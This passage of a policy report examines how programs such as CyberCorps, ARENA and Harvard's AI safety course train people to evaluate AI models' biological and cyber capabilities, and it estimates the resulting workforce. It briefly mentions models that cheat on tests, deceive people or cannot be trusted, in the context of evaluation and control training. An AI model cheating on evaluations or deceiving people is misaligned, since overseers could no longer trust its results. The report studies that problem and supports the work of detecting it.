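NSF's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026) counts 5,341 graduates up to October 2025. It doesn't give a reliable total for each year, but 2,979 scholars started their first job between 2015 and October 2025, or about 275 a year. Allowing for those still looking for work, the program probably produces around 300 graduates a year. Just over half earn master's degrees, about 40% bachelor's and 3.5% doctorates.

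NSF puts the placement rate at 95.3%, or 4,724 of 4,959 graduates. NSF excludes another 410 who were still looking for work and had not reached the 18-month limit. Including them lowers the rate to 88%. Excluding them is defensible because many will find jobs, and about four-fifths of the scholars who found work did so within six months. But the exclusion makes the rate a poor guide during a hiring freeze, because graduates who can't find work don't lower the rate until they reach the 18-month limit.

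The National Security Agency (NSA) has hired 846 CyberCorps graduates, more than any other employer, followed by the Navy with 443 and MITRE with 355. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, has hired 72 since the program began. Graduates are probably most likely to become evaluators at the NSA, because President Trump's June order gave it a role in classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. Outsiders would have trouble counting the graduates who do this work.

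Job titles indicate only roughly whether scholars test AI models. The titles scholars reported to OPM include associate AI security researcher, cyber range engineer and exploitation analyst, and people in any of these jobs might test models. But much unrelated work also qualifies. NSF's sample job descriptions include a Texas auditor who checks whether police agencies protect criminal justice data properly, and a California forensic specialist who recovers electronic evidence of hazardous-waste violations.

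### What the AI version teaches

In February 2026, NSF renamed the program CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service and extended it to what it calls CyberAI, meaning the use of AI in cybersecurity and the protection of AI systems. A university applying for a new scholarship grant must choose one of two focus areas, Cyber or AI. In the Cyber area, scholars take at least four cybersecurity courses and two AI courses. In the AI area, they take at least four AI courses and two cybersecurity courses. A university in the Cyber area may not need separate AI courses, because NSF's *FAQ* allows it to argue that the AI material in its security courses is equivalent.

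Neither focus area requires students to learn how to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Like MATS's Systems Security track, the AI area concentrates on protecting AI systems. Tricking a company's chatbot into revealing private data, for example, exposes a weakness in the chatbot but doesn't measure how well it could attack someone else.

The table shows the NSF-supported teaching that comes closest to cyber evaluation.

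| University or group | What it teaches | Does it cover testing models' offensive capability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Texas at Dallas | AI-proficient cybersecurity for "offense and defense" | Possibly; the project title doesn't settle it |
| Florida State University | "Offensive AI model security" | Probably attacks on AI models themselves |
| ACTION, an AI research institute | Six courses, including one on AI alignment and one on manipulation of AI systems | Not as the main subject of any course |
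| Oregon State University | A year's practical work, including penetration testing for schools and local governments | No, but students learn relevant attack skills |
| Arizona State University | Academic courses combined with hacking challenges | No, but evaluators give models similar challenges |

The Dallas project is one of the first 14 CyberAI awards that NSF announced in July 2026, and the only one with "offense" in its title. That could mean teaching students to attack systems with AI's help, which would be useful experience for an evaluator but isn't the same as measuring what a model can do. Most of the other titles are about using AI in cybersecurity or training a government workforce. NSF and the NSA have also developed two model programs of study, one on securing AI and the other on using AI for cybersecurity. None of the published titles and descriptions clearly describes a funded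 curriculum in evaluating AI models' offensive capabilities.

An Oregon State student who has spent a year on practical security work and taken two AI courses already has much of what UK AISI wants in a cybersecurity engineer. A module on AI cyber evaluation would give students some of the experience that evaluation employers ask for. They could run a model on hacking challenges they have solved themselves, then work out whether each failure came from the model or from a badly built test. The module would not take much work to add, since universities could reuse challenges they already have.

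The government has also begun applying the AI requirement to students on older grants. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* described an email telling universities that each new scholar needed a plan for gaining skills in both AI and cybersecurity. According to CyberScoop, OPM and NSF warned that students enrolling now would be unemployable in two or three years without AI skills. Some scholars who had enrolled before the change feared being "left out to dry." They had reason to worry, but the more immediate problem for many graduates was a shortage of government jobs, whatever their skills.

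### Cancelled job offers and the threat of debt

Agencies began withdrawing job offers from scholars in February 2025. The agencies included NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Contract Management Agency (Defense One, 2025). The NSA, the program's largest employer, also stopped hiring. A letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand about a similar Defense Department scholarship quoted an NSA notice announcing a hiring freeze under a memo dated February 28. A government shutdown that autumn caused more disruption.

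Competition for these jobs may have been growing even before the cuts. At the program's January 2024 job fair, 835 students met 426 agency representatives. A year later, two weeks before Trump took office, 946 students met 338 representatives.

NSF paused new enrollment in autumn 2025 and lifted the pause in January 2026. It recorded 64 new scholarships for 2025, down from 477 in 2024. CyberScoop reported that the administration had proposed cutting the program's funding by 65% for fiscal year 2026. Congress kept funding it, according to a CyberScoop opinion piece urging the administration to support the program. The enrollment gap will mean fewer graduates in 2027 and 2028, possibly just as agencies want to hire again.

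The 18-month deadline became a serious threat to scholars who had done everything the program asked. Someone who graduated in May 2025 would normally have had until November 2026 to start a qualifying job. Scholars must find their own jobs, though the program provides job fairs and other help. One email suggested that they "get creative." A master's student told CyberScoop that they had risked lifelong debt "because of the whims of someone else."

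OPM responded in November 2025 by promising to work with NSF on giving graduates more time once the shutdown ended, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). The agency didn't say how much time. It also said that no scholars had been "sent to repayment." Presumably it meant that none had been sent there because of the current hiring problems, since NSF counts 170 graduates in repayment over the program's history. MeriTalk's *CISA opens 100 cyber roles for students through CyberCorps program* later said the mass deferment had given graduates more time.

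In December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) invited scholars to apply for 100 positions (Route Fifty, *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students*, 2025). Some were summer internships for undergraduates, who would still need a job after graduating. Even if all 100 had been permanent jobs, they would have covered only about a quarter of the 410 graduates who were looking for work that October. An undated OPM notice offers agencies a CyberCorps talent pool that appears to contain 549 people, some of whom may also be students looking for internships.

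Agencies can hire scholars without the usual competition, so they could fill posts quickly if they had the money and permission to hire. OPM promised to encourage agencies to use the program and reminded scholars that state and local jobs can also qualify. These steps may have kept many graduates out of debt. But a deferment only postpones the problem, and neither OPM nor NSF has published how many of the 410 have since found work.

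### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The UK government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 with £8.22 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. LASR is a partnership rather than a single laboratory, and it is separate from LASR Labs, an AI safety research program. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* lists Plexal, Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast, the Foreign Office and DSIT among the organizations involved.

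Plexal's *LASR work commences* announced support for an initial ten doctoral students in Oxford's mathematical and physical sciences. TechRadar's *UK Government reveals all on its new bid to boost AI Security* describes the students' subject as AI and machine-learning security. CyberCorps has 300 graduates a year, most with master's or bachelor's degrees. Only about ten a year earn a doctorate, so the two programs differ less in the number of researchers they train than in total size.

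LASR's link to government model testing is indirect. UK AISI was part of DSIT when the laboratory began, and The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* says its mission covers risks "to and from AI," which could include models that attack networks. But the three research calls LASR had announced by March 2026 were about securing AI infrastructure, AI agents and the supply chains behind AI models. Its opportunities page didn't mention placements at UK AISI, and LASR had no doctoral places open.

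A doctorate usually takes three or four years in Britain, so few if any of the first ten students can have finished. Living in Britain for four years could help a foreign student qualify for a Security Check at UK AISI, though not normally for Developed Vetting. LASR's page lists no requirement to work for the government afterward, so graduates may well go to AI companies or universities.

### What a service obligation retains

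CyberCorps offers some fairly encouraging evidence on whether people stay after working off their scholarships. OPM surveyed 440 graduates who had finished their obligation one to eight years earlier, and 227 of them (52%) had stayed in their first position for at least three years, the longest possible obligation.

The share still in government could have been higher than this figure, because OPM counted a move to a different job at the same agency as leaving the position. It could also have been lower, because graduates who had left public service may have been less likely to answer. People willing to promise several years of government work may have wanted a government career even without the scholarship.

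If the service obligation strongly affects how long graduates stay, many should leave soon after it ends. The survey results can't show whether they do, because they group people by years in their first position and combine those who owed different amounts of service. OPM updated its tracking system in May 2025 to collect better data on how long graduates stay. It could use those data to publish how many months before or after the end of their obligation people left.

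The threat of repayment is probably weakest for the graduates AI companies most want. The largest CyberCorps debts roughly equal a year's pay at Anthropic's rate for fellows, and a company could cover one with a signing bonus. A graduate without such an offer would have to keep looking for a government job, even during a hiring freeze.

The obligation also ties scholars to a type of employer, which would make it a poor way to retain evaluators, who can do the same work for many employers. A scholar who spends two years auditing Texas police agencies has met the obligation in full without ever testing a model. One who leaves the NSA early to test models at an AI company would still be working as an evaluator but could owe the government tens of thousands of dollars.

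A service requirement also can't keep anyone in a job that doesn't exist. If the government had paid for 20 people to train as evaluators in return for two years at CAISSI, they would now be facing a debt while they waited for the center to start hiring again. CyberCorps's early agreements were fairer, because they released graduates if the government had no position for them. A similar clause would be sensible in any scholarship for evaluators. Some people might then put less effort into finding a job, but the government could require proof that they had applied for suitable ones.

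A scholarship for evaluators could also let recipients meet their service obligation by testing models at approved nonprofits or research centers. CyberCorps already accepts work at MITRE and the national laboratories. The government would lose some direct control over its graduates, but it would keep more of the skills it paid for. In a 2024 CSET study, faculty who run CyberCorps programs suggested judging the programs by more than whether every graduate gets a federal job.

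OPM could start by adding a question to the employment form that scholars already submit each year, asking whether their main task is testing AI models. The question would cost little and give the government its first count of CyberCorps graduates in evaluation roles.

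## University degrees and short courses in biosecurity and model evaluation

CyberCorps scholars now have to learn some AI alongside cybersecurity, but a biosecurity student can finish a master's degree without studying AI. People who want to learn model evaluation can take an intensive course or a university class in AI safety, but these teach very little biology. No full degree seems to teach both biosecurity and model evaluation.

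### What biosecurity students learn

Georgetown University's master's in biohazardous threat agents and emerging infectious diseases takes two semesters of full-time study. Students need 30 credits, 16 of them from six required courses. Georgetown's *Biohazardous Threat Agents & Emerging Infectious Diseases (MS)* lists the six as the microbiology of threat agents, bioterrorism, agroterrorism, homeland security, defense threat reduction and a seminar with visiting experts.

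One elective is about AI. According to Georgetown University's *Course Descriptions*, an expert spends the first hour of each class introducing an AI technology, and the students spend the second discussing how to regulate it. The description doesn't mention testing models, and none of the courses listed for the degree is a programming course.

The descriptions of the required courses don't mention laboratory work either. A graduate should be able to help with the first step of an evaluation, stating the threat. But judging whether a model's laboratory advice would work takes hands-on laboratory experience, which students would need to have already.

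George Mason University's biodefense master's is slightly longer, at 36 credits. Its seven core courses include one on bacteria and toxins, one on viruses and one on research design, and the rest are mostly about strategy and policy. *Biodefense, MS* lists no AI course, and the closest elective to programming is an introduction to data analysis for policy. Students can take up to six elective credits outside the policy school if their adviser agrees, so they could probably fit in two machine-learning classes.

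Other degrees lean toward public health. Tulane University's *Master of Science (MS) in Health Security* requires biostatistics and epidemiology, which would be useful for running uplift studies, but the program is meant for future emergency planners.

These are small programs. Peterson's *Program in Biodefense*, a college directory listing, reports 14 master's degrees and two doctorates for George Mason University but doesn't state the year. Georgetown University's program page, *Master of Science*, gives no number of graduates or placement rate, and describes graduates' jobs only in general terms, as public health and security posts in government and the private sector. George Mason names some of its graduates' employers, including the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. As with CyberCorps, these names don't show which graduates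 test AI models.

The route into policy is easier to follow. Brian O'Neil worked at several biotech startups before coming to Georgetown to move into policy. Bill Daddio, an adjunct professor there, recommended the Horizon Fellowship to him. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* reported that he would start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, and then move to the executive branch. He is only one graduate, and the university chose to profile him, but the degree helped him move into policy, as its curriculum suggests it would. O'Neil already had technical experience and needed policy knowledge and contacts. A biologist who wants to evaluate models needs engineering practice instead, which the degree doesn't offer.

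Shorter biosecurity courses have the same emphasis. Georgetown's online certificate consists of four courses from the master's, worth 12 credits, according to the university's *About the Program*. The Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities* describes a ten-month, part-time fellowship at Johns Hopkins and a bootcamp for mid-career professionals that combines an online course with two days in person. The fellowship and bootcamp both focus on policy and professional contacts.

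### What ARENA students build

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week, full-time course in London that teaches engineering skills for alignment research. The first week covers neural networks and is optional. Students then spend a week each on models' internal workings, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation, and finish with a week-long project.

During the evaluation week, they build tests of both alignment and dangerous capabilities. The exercises follow roughly the order in which an evaluator would work:

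1. Describe a threat and decide what a model would have to do to show that it is real.
2. Write code that sends questions to a model and collects its answers.
3. Build a pipeline in which a language model writes large numbers of test questions.
4. Run the test in Inspect, the UK AISI framework that SecureBio used for ABC-Bench.
5. Build an agent that can act as well as answer, and improve the software around it so that it performs better.

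A newer set of exercises covers AI control, meaning ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists five sets of evaluation exercises, all free online. A biologist could try them before applying.

Students can go further in their projects, such as one from the ARENA curriculum that tried to reproduce published results on leading models' capabilities. Tania Sadhani discusses it in *AI safety evaluations with Inspect* (Farlow and Sadhani), a podcast she cohosts with support from a security firm.

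ARENA surveys everyone on the last day, so its response rate is 100%, compared with 46% for MATS's 2024 survey. The table uses ARENA's reports on the courses that began in January and May 2026.

| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | About 370 | 571 |
| Finished and surveyed | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in evaluations, before and after (out of 10) | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
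| Confidence in designing one | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |
| Estimated time to learn the evaluation week's material alone | 1.6 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Confirmed full-time AI safety jobs | None reported | 6 |

Students rated their own skills, and ARENA did not report a test that could check the ratings. Confidence may also rise just because people have finished a demanding course. Students estimated that learning the evaluation material alone would have taken little more than the week they spent on it, while learning reinforcement learning alone would have taken about three weeks. Some students on the May course said the evaluation exercises were less polished than the others and gave less feedback. They wanted more help telling a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to use baselines and statistical significance.

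All six people with confirmed jobs had their offers before the course started, so ARENA can't have helped them get hired. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which came about through ARENA or its shared office. ARENA calls those two "counterfactual placements," which is premature because neither person had been hired yet.

ARENA lists one graduate of the May course as not planning to pursue a role in AI safety, the lowest of its outcome categories, although that person intended to work at the intersection of AI safety and biosecurity. For anyone trying to train biological evaluators, this may have been the most promising result in the cohort.

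ARENA appears to train more people than George Mason's biodefense program. Its two 2026 courses had 55 graduates in total, and the earlier ARENA 5.0 and 6.0 courses had 28 and 27 respectively. Few of the graduates are likely to have been biologists, though the May cohort included someone with expertise in epidemiology.

*An Opinionated Evals Reading List*, published by the model evaluation organization Apollo Research, recommends ARENA's exercises on using models to write test questions and discloses that Apollo was involved in them. Apollo's involvement makes the recommendation weak as an independent endorsement, but it also means that working evaluators helped shape what students learn.

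### Harvard's replication assignments

Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. Applicants had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, a known result in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely. They could get up to $40 for computing, according to Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025).

Admitted students then reproduced one of five suggested papers and added a variation, such as different prompts or another model. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four. Students could extend a replication or attempt new research, and had to produce a five-to-ten-page paper and a poster. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, Barak offered about $500 per final project for computing, and most students used much less.

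Students who repeat a test under different conditions learn how easily a result can change, which an evaluator needs to know. But most of the projects described were about how models behave rather than whether they could help with an attack. One suggested project, a benchmark for AI scams, came closer to the latter.

Demand for the course was also high, with Barak's team receiving 274 expressions of interest for a class of about 65. In Harvard University's *2025 Fall Harvard FAS Course Evaluation* (2025), 44 of the 65 students responded, and 66% of the 35 who rated the course overall called it excellent. These ratings measure satisfaction, and the university published no comparable count of what students did next.

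A biologist might struggle to get into courses like these. ARENA sets a coding test and selects partly for skill in Python. The University of Tübingen's AI safety course is for master's students in machine learning, computer science or related fields. *AI Safety* (Geiping, 2026) recommends that students first study deep learning, statistical machine learning or language models.

### Courses that cover both fields

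The closest thing to a combined program began in February 2026. *International Programme on AI Evaluations* describes a course of about 20 hours a week, taught online until April, with a week in Valencia in May. Students completed ten modules, each with a small practical project, on subjects such as benchmarks, red-teaming and experimental methods. The week in Valencia included small workshops on cyber evaluations and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations. Teams also designed and ran original evaluations with expert mentors.

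The organizers hoped to turn this pilot into a full master's the following academic year. Unless they greatly expanded the workshops, it would still be a degree in evaluation with a little biology. It would suit virologists more than software engineers, who would still need to learn the biology.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online courses, teaches biosecurity and model evaluation separately. It recommends its biosecurity course to newcomers, and it covers evaluation in its technical AI safety course. *Unit 3* of that course includes 40 minutes of core reading on evaluation, plus exercises. That is enough for students to find out whether the subject interests them, but not to learn how to build a test.

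For *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, BlueDot Impact staff looked up all 342 participants online and supplemented this with a survey in January 2024. They estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when they were admitted and that 123 (36%) later did so roughly full time. Looking everyone up avoids the missing replies that make MATS's surveys hard to interpret. But staff had to judge from online profiles who counted, and some of the 105 newcomers would have entered this fast-growing field anyway. The figure also includes all AI safety work, not just evaluation, and does not cover the biosecurity course.

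In 2026, BlueDot Impact ran the AIxBio hackathon with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and Apart Research, which organizes AI safety hackathons. Organizers helped participants form teams across disciplines. After a Saturday morning briefing on threats, the teams had the rest of the weekend to build something. Three of the four tracks covered DNA order screening, security for benchtop DNA synthesizers, and early warning of pandemics. The fourth covered other biosecurity tools, including automated assessment of AI-designed proteins. A biologist could learn a lot there about working with engineers, but no track covered testing whether AI models are dangerous.

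| Course | Length | Usual entrant | Biology | Practice in building evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgetown master's | 2 semesters, full time | Future biosecurity professional | Threats and policy | None listed |
| Georgetown certificate | 4 online courses | Same | Threats and policy | None listed |
| ARENA | 5 weeks, full time | Strong Python programmer | None listed | 1 week, plus a project |
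| Harvard AI safety course | 1 semester | Mostly graduate students | None listed | Replications and a project |
| International Programme | About 3 months, part time, plus 1 week | Graduate student or decision-maker | Short workshop | Throughout |
| AIxBio hackathon | 1 weekend | Anyone, including beginners | Briefing and project | Defensive tools instead |

### Teaching biologists or teaching engineers

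Judging by course lengths, it seems easier to teach biologists to evaluate models than to teach engineers biosecurity. At the usual American rate of about 45 hours of work per credit, Georgetown's certificate takes about 540 hours and its master's about 1,350. ARENA's evaluation week takes about 40 hours. An engineer who completed the master's might still be unable to tell whether a laboratory protocol would work.

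That comparison makes the biologist's route look easier than it is, though. ARENA's students had already passed a coding test and spent up to three weeks on machine learning before they reached evaluations. A biologist who has never programmed would need months of preparation.

Engineers don't necessarily need a virologist's judgment, either, since software engineers on UK AISI's Chem-Bio team work alongside scientists who have it. Those who want to learn some biology can start early at George Mason, which lets strong undergraduates in any major begin its biodefense master's before they finish their first degree. A computer science student could therefore graduate with both degrees.

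Employers' requirements suggest that biology is harder to learn on the job than machine learning. UK AISI's virologist post and RAND's biosecurity residencies both required specialist expertise but not a background in machine-learning research, so both evidently expected a good biologist to learn the rest from colleagues. Jobs testing specialized biological models are an exception. Computational biologists are the obvious candidates for those jobs, and a week at ARENA or a biosecurity certificate would not replace their experience.

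For most biological evaluations, it makes more sense to teach biologists how to evaluate models and to hire engineers for the infrastructure. This choice rarely arises in cybersecurity, where a penetration tester who programs well could probably start with the evaluation week. But each of ARENA's 2026 cohorts included only one cybersecurity practitioner.

### How coding agents change the balance

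AI coding agents strengthen the case for teaching model evaluation to biologists, because the agents now do much of the programming. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, released a small evaluation tool whose instructions are to have a coding agent read the manual and then build the tests. UK AISI offers more than 200 ready-made benchmarks for Inspect, so a beginner can often adapt a test instead of writing one from scratch.

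UK AISI's *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for coding agents that work on those benchmarks, illustrates how people and agents divide the work. An agent can repair an evaluation that doesn't meet the project's standards, review someone else's code, estimate what a run will cost and write up the results. It can also search the records of a test for runs in which the model cheated, refused on ethical grounds or failed because of a network fault. The person decides what else to look for and whether each kind of problem should invalidate a success, a failure or both. The file lists GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the frontier models, so it was written for weaker agents than those available today.

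Harvard's head teaching assistant wrote that students couldn't simply run Claude Code on the original code because they had to add a variation to each replication, but that better tools might soon make the variations too easy as well.

AI models can explain a great deal of biology to an engineer who is learning it, but relying on them in an evaluation is riskier. A coding agent's mistake often makes the program crash or fail a check, whereas an engineer may not notice when a model gives wrong advice about growing cells. Asking a second model doesn't help much if both make the same error, so someone still has to know the right answer or test it in a laboratory.

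Biologists who rely on coding agents face a milder version of this problem, because a program can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. It can also give the model being tested faulty instructions, as happened in some of UK AISI's July cyber tests. To spot such flaws, biologists need to read what the model did, try the task themselves and check whether the score could be due to chance. Courses for biologists could spend less time on writing code and more on these checks, as some of ARENA's students requested.

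## How many evaluators the programs produce: a comparison and an estimate

Most organizers publish much less about what happens to their graduates than ARENA and CyberCorps do. In the table, "about" and "perhaps" mark estimates.

| Program | Graduates a year | Share working on biological or cyber evaluation | Outcome reported | Time of measurement | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
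| MATS | About 200, before it added a third yearly cohort | Perhaps 3–7% | 78% working on alignment, including independently | About six months to two years after the program | 46% |
| ERA AIxBio | Perhaps 16–24 | Unknown | About half in biosecurity jobs | Within about seven weeks | Unknown |
| Pivotal biodefense | At least 20 planned | Unknown, probably small | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| SPAR biosecurity | About 30 in one spring round | 1 project in 13 | Some found jobs; no number | Unknown | Unknown |
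| Horizon | About 22 | Unknown; none in the first class | Over 90% in policy or government jobs | Right after the fellowship | Unknown |
| TechCongress congressional fellowship | About 15 | None | None | None | None |
| RAND biosecurity residency | Unknown; at least three posts | All | Names of employers only | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic Fellows | About 120 | Unknown; security is one of five workstreams | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
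| UK AISI fixed-term posts | Not a course; 15 hires on one published list | Unknown | None | None | None |
| CyberCorps | About 300 | Unknown | 95% placed | October 2025, for all graduates since 2001 | Reporting is compulsory |
| George Mason biodefense | 16, year unknown | Unknown | Names of employers only | Unknown | Unknown |
| ARENA | 55 in the first half of 2026 | Unknown; all spend a week on evaluation in general | 6 of 26 had AI safety jobs | Last day of the May course | 100% |

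The outcome percentages measure different things, so ranking the programs by them would be a mistake. CyberCorps's 95% includes people who audit police databases. Anthropic's 35% counts only jobs at Anthropic, which says it has helped many more fellows move to full-time safety work elsewhere but gives no number.

Nobody has published how many graduates become biological or cyber evaluators, but we can make a rough estimate and identify which missing figures would improve it most.

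### The calculation

The estimate uses two formulas:

- Entrants a year = graduates a year × share trained in biological or cyber evaluation × share of those who take evaluation roles
- Long-run workforce = entrants a year ÷ share of evaluators who leave each year

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the programs together have 400 graduates a year, 10% of them train in biological or cyber evaluation, and 40% of that group take evaluation roles. That gives 16 new evaluators a year. If a quarter of evaluators leave each year, the workforce will eventually settle at 64, the size at which 16 people also leave each year.

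The programs would take years to reach the long-run figure. Starting from zero, they would have supplied 16 evaluators after one year, 28 after two, 37 after three and 44 after four. The biosecurity fellowships described earlier are mostly in their first year, so the long-run figure is a poor guide to how many of their graduates will be testing models in 2027.

If the share of evaluators leaving each year fell from 25% to 20%, the workforce in the example would grow from 64 to 80. To get the same increase without improving retention, the programs would need another 100 graduates a year.

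### How many people train in evaluation

For the real programs, it is easier to estimate how many people work on relevant projects than to separately estimate the total number of graduates and the share of them who do such work.

| Program | Low | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | 12 | 24 | Four evaluation-focused biosecurity streams, one or two fellows each, three cohorts a year |
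| Anthropic Fellows | 6 | 24 | 5–20% of about 120 fellows |
| ERA AIxBio | 2 | 6 | One fellow per cohort, or a quarter of 24 |
| SPAR | 2 | 6 | One project with two or three people, once or twice a year |
| Pivotal and CBAI | 0 | 6 | Up to three fellows each |
| CyberCorps | 0 | 6 | Up to 2% of 300 graduates |
| Total | 22 | 72 | |

The high figure for Anthropic assumes that fellows split evenly among the five workstreams and that everyone in the security stream tests what models can do. The low figure allows for a smaller stream in which some fellows build defenses instead. The CyberCorps figures are guesses because no published curriculum clearly covers testing models' offensive abilities.

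The table leaves out ARENA because its evaluation week isn't specific to biology or cybersecurity, and RAND because its residents are experienced people who start in an evaluation role. Including either would raise the total slightly.

SPAR's project list offers a rough check on the estimate in the table. One of its 137 projects in spring 2026 was a biological evaluation, and four others were labeled as cyber risk. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical AI safety fellowships this year. If those fellowships had the same mix of projects as SPAR, between 15 and 90 of the graduates would have worked on biological or cyber evaluation. That is close to the table's range, although SPAR may not be typical and some of its cyber projects may not have been evaluations.

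According to the same overview, many technical fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many take less than 3% of applicants. If this is right, funding extra places would not necessarily produce more graduates.

### People who attend several programs

Adding up the programs' graduates counts some people more than once. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. ERA seems to feed other programs, since 20% of its fellows did another fellowship afterward and only about 10% had done one before. Among MATS fellows, 15% had done another fellowship before and 7% did one afterward.

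People also move between programs in less obvious directions. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists someone who had already completed fellowships at MATS and LASR Labs. Others repeat a program. A commenter on Clay's post wrote that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

If 21.5% of people attend exactly two programs and the rest attend one, there are 1.215 completions per person. The totals of 22 and 72 completions then correspond to about 18 and 59 people.

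This correction could be too large, because someone's other fellowship may have had nothing to do with evaluation, in which case the table counts them only once. It could also be too small. Clay suspected that people often leave junior programs off their profiles, and estimated that the data covered only a third to a half of all alumni. Clay's counts are also not fully consistent. They include nine direct moves between two governance fellowships, GovAI and IAPS, but only four IAPS alumni who had done any other fellowship.

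### Low and high estimates

The next unknown is what share of trained people go on to evaluation roles. For the low estimate, half find work in the field, as in ERA's first AIxBio cohort, and two-fifths of those test models, which gives 20%. For the high estimate, three-quarters stay in the field, as MATS reports for its older alumni, and two-thirds of those test models, which gives 50%. The two-fifths and two-thirds are guesses.

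Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, but did not formally define that work and described the judgments as "eyeballing it a bit." People who have left the field may also be less likely to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. About 30 people in the same data worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

In the low estimate, 33% of evaluators leave each year, which corresponds to an average stay of three years, as in the earlier illustration of UK AISI renewing half of its two-year terms. In the high estimate, 20% leave each year, based on the survey in which 52% of CyberCorps graduates had stayed in their first position for at least three years. The true rate could be lower, because an evaluator who moved from one tester to another would count as a leaver by that measure. It could also be higher, because those CyberCorps graduates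 had promised to work in government and most evaluators have not.

| | Low | Illustrative example | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completions with evaluation training, per year | 22 | 40 | 72 |
| Different people | 18 | 33 | 59 |
| Share taking evaluation roles | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Entrants per year | 4 | 13 | 30 |
| Share leaving per year | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Long-run workforce | 11 | 53 | 148 |

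In the example, correcting for people who attend several programs lowers the number of entrants from 16 to 13 and the workforce from 64 to 53.

The high workforce estimate is more than 13 times the low one, and the largest source of the gap is uncertainty about how many people the programs train. Using the high figure for only the number trained would raise the low estimate from 11 to 36. Using the high figure for only the people taking evaluation roles would raise it to 27, and using only the lower leaving rate would raise it to 18.

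The number who train is also the easiest unknown to resolve, since organizers already know what each fellow worked on. The low and high totals differ by 50 completions, and Anthropic's security stream accounts for the largest part of that difference, 18 completions. The share of graduates who take evaluation roles is harder to find out because someone has to follow them after they leave, and it could easily fall outside the 20% to 50% range.

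Even 30 entrants a year would not be many. In the UK AISI illustration, the institute alone would need about 33 new technical staff a year, although not all of them would test biological or cyber capabilities.

### Where current evaluators came from

Another way to judge the programs is to look at how people who already test models got into the work. Public profiles give the backgrounds of 19 people who test models or lead organizations that do. Seven are at SecureBio, nine work or have worked at METR, and one each is at Apollo Research, Lila Sciences and Palisade Research. METR mostly tests how well AI agents can act on their own, and Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, so this sample is broader than biological and cyber evaluation.

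| Employer | Training program | Research | Industry | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| METR | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Apollo, Lila and Palisade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Of the 17 people with a clear background, three (18%) had been through a program, and none of their profiles mentions training in biological or cyber evaluation. METR's profile of Thomas Kwa describes interpretability research at MATS and work at a research institute. MATS lists an AIxBio policy fellowship at Johns Hopkins in the background of SecureBio's Coleman Breen. The fellowship may have been an ordinary job with "fellow" in its title, which would reduce the count to two.

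The third is Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a MATS alum. MATS quotes Hobbhahn as saying Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." If that is right, counting Hobbhahn as one evaluator greatly understates what the program achieved, because Apollo has since hired many others. The formulas above do not account for this effect. One founder could matter more than a cohort of ordinary hires, but founders are too rare for a program to count on producing one.

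SecureBio has drawn mainly on academic biology. According to MATS, its head of AI research has a PhD in virology and worked on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, and Seth Donoughe has a biology doctorate from Harvard. The Lila evaluator, whom MATS also describes, has a PhD in theoretical physics.

METR has hired more people from industry than from research. Thomas Broadley was a web developer for four and a half years, Mischa Spiegelmock cofounded two software companies, and Neev Parikh worked at Stripe, a payments company. Mark Ballew had worked on computing infrastructure for more than 15 years, and Max Hasin had applied machine learning in healthcare. The two from research are Megan Kinniment, who leads benchmark creation, and Lucas Sato, who leads the running of evaluations. The director of Palisade Research, which studies AI's offensive cyber capabilities, previously worked in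 information security at Anthropic.

This is a small convenience sample. Even if it were random, three out of 17 would be compatible with a true share from about 6% to 41%. Short biographies can leave out a fellowship, which would make the programs look less important than they are. But all seven SecureBio staff in the sample are MATS mentors, and people with ties to one training program may be more likely than their colleagues to have attended another. The sample also has nobody from UK AISI, the NSA or AI companies' own testing teams, which probably employ many cyber evaluators.

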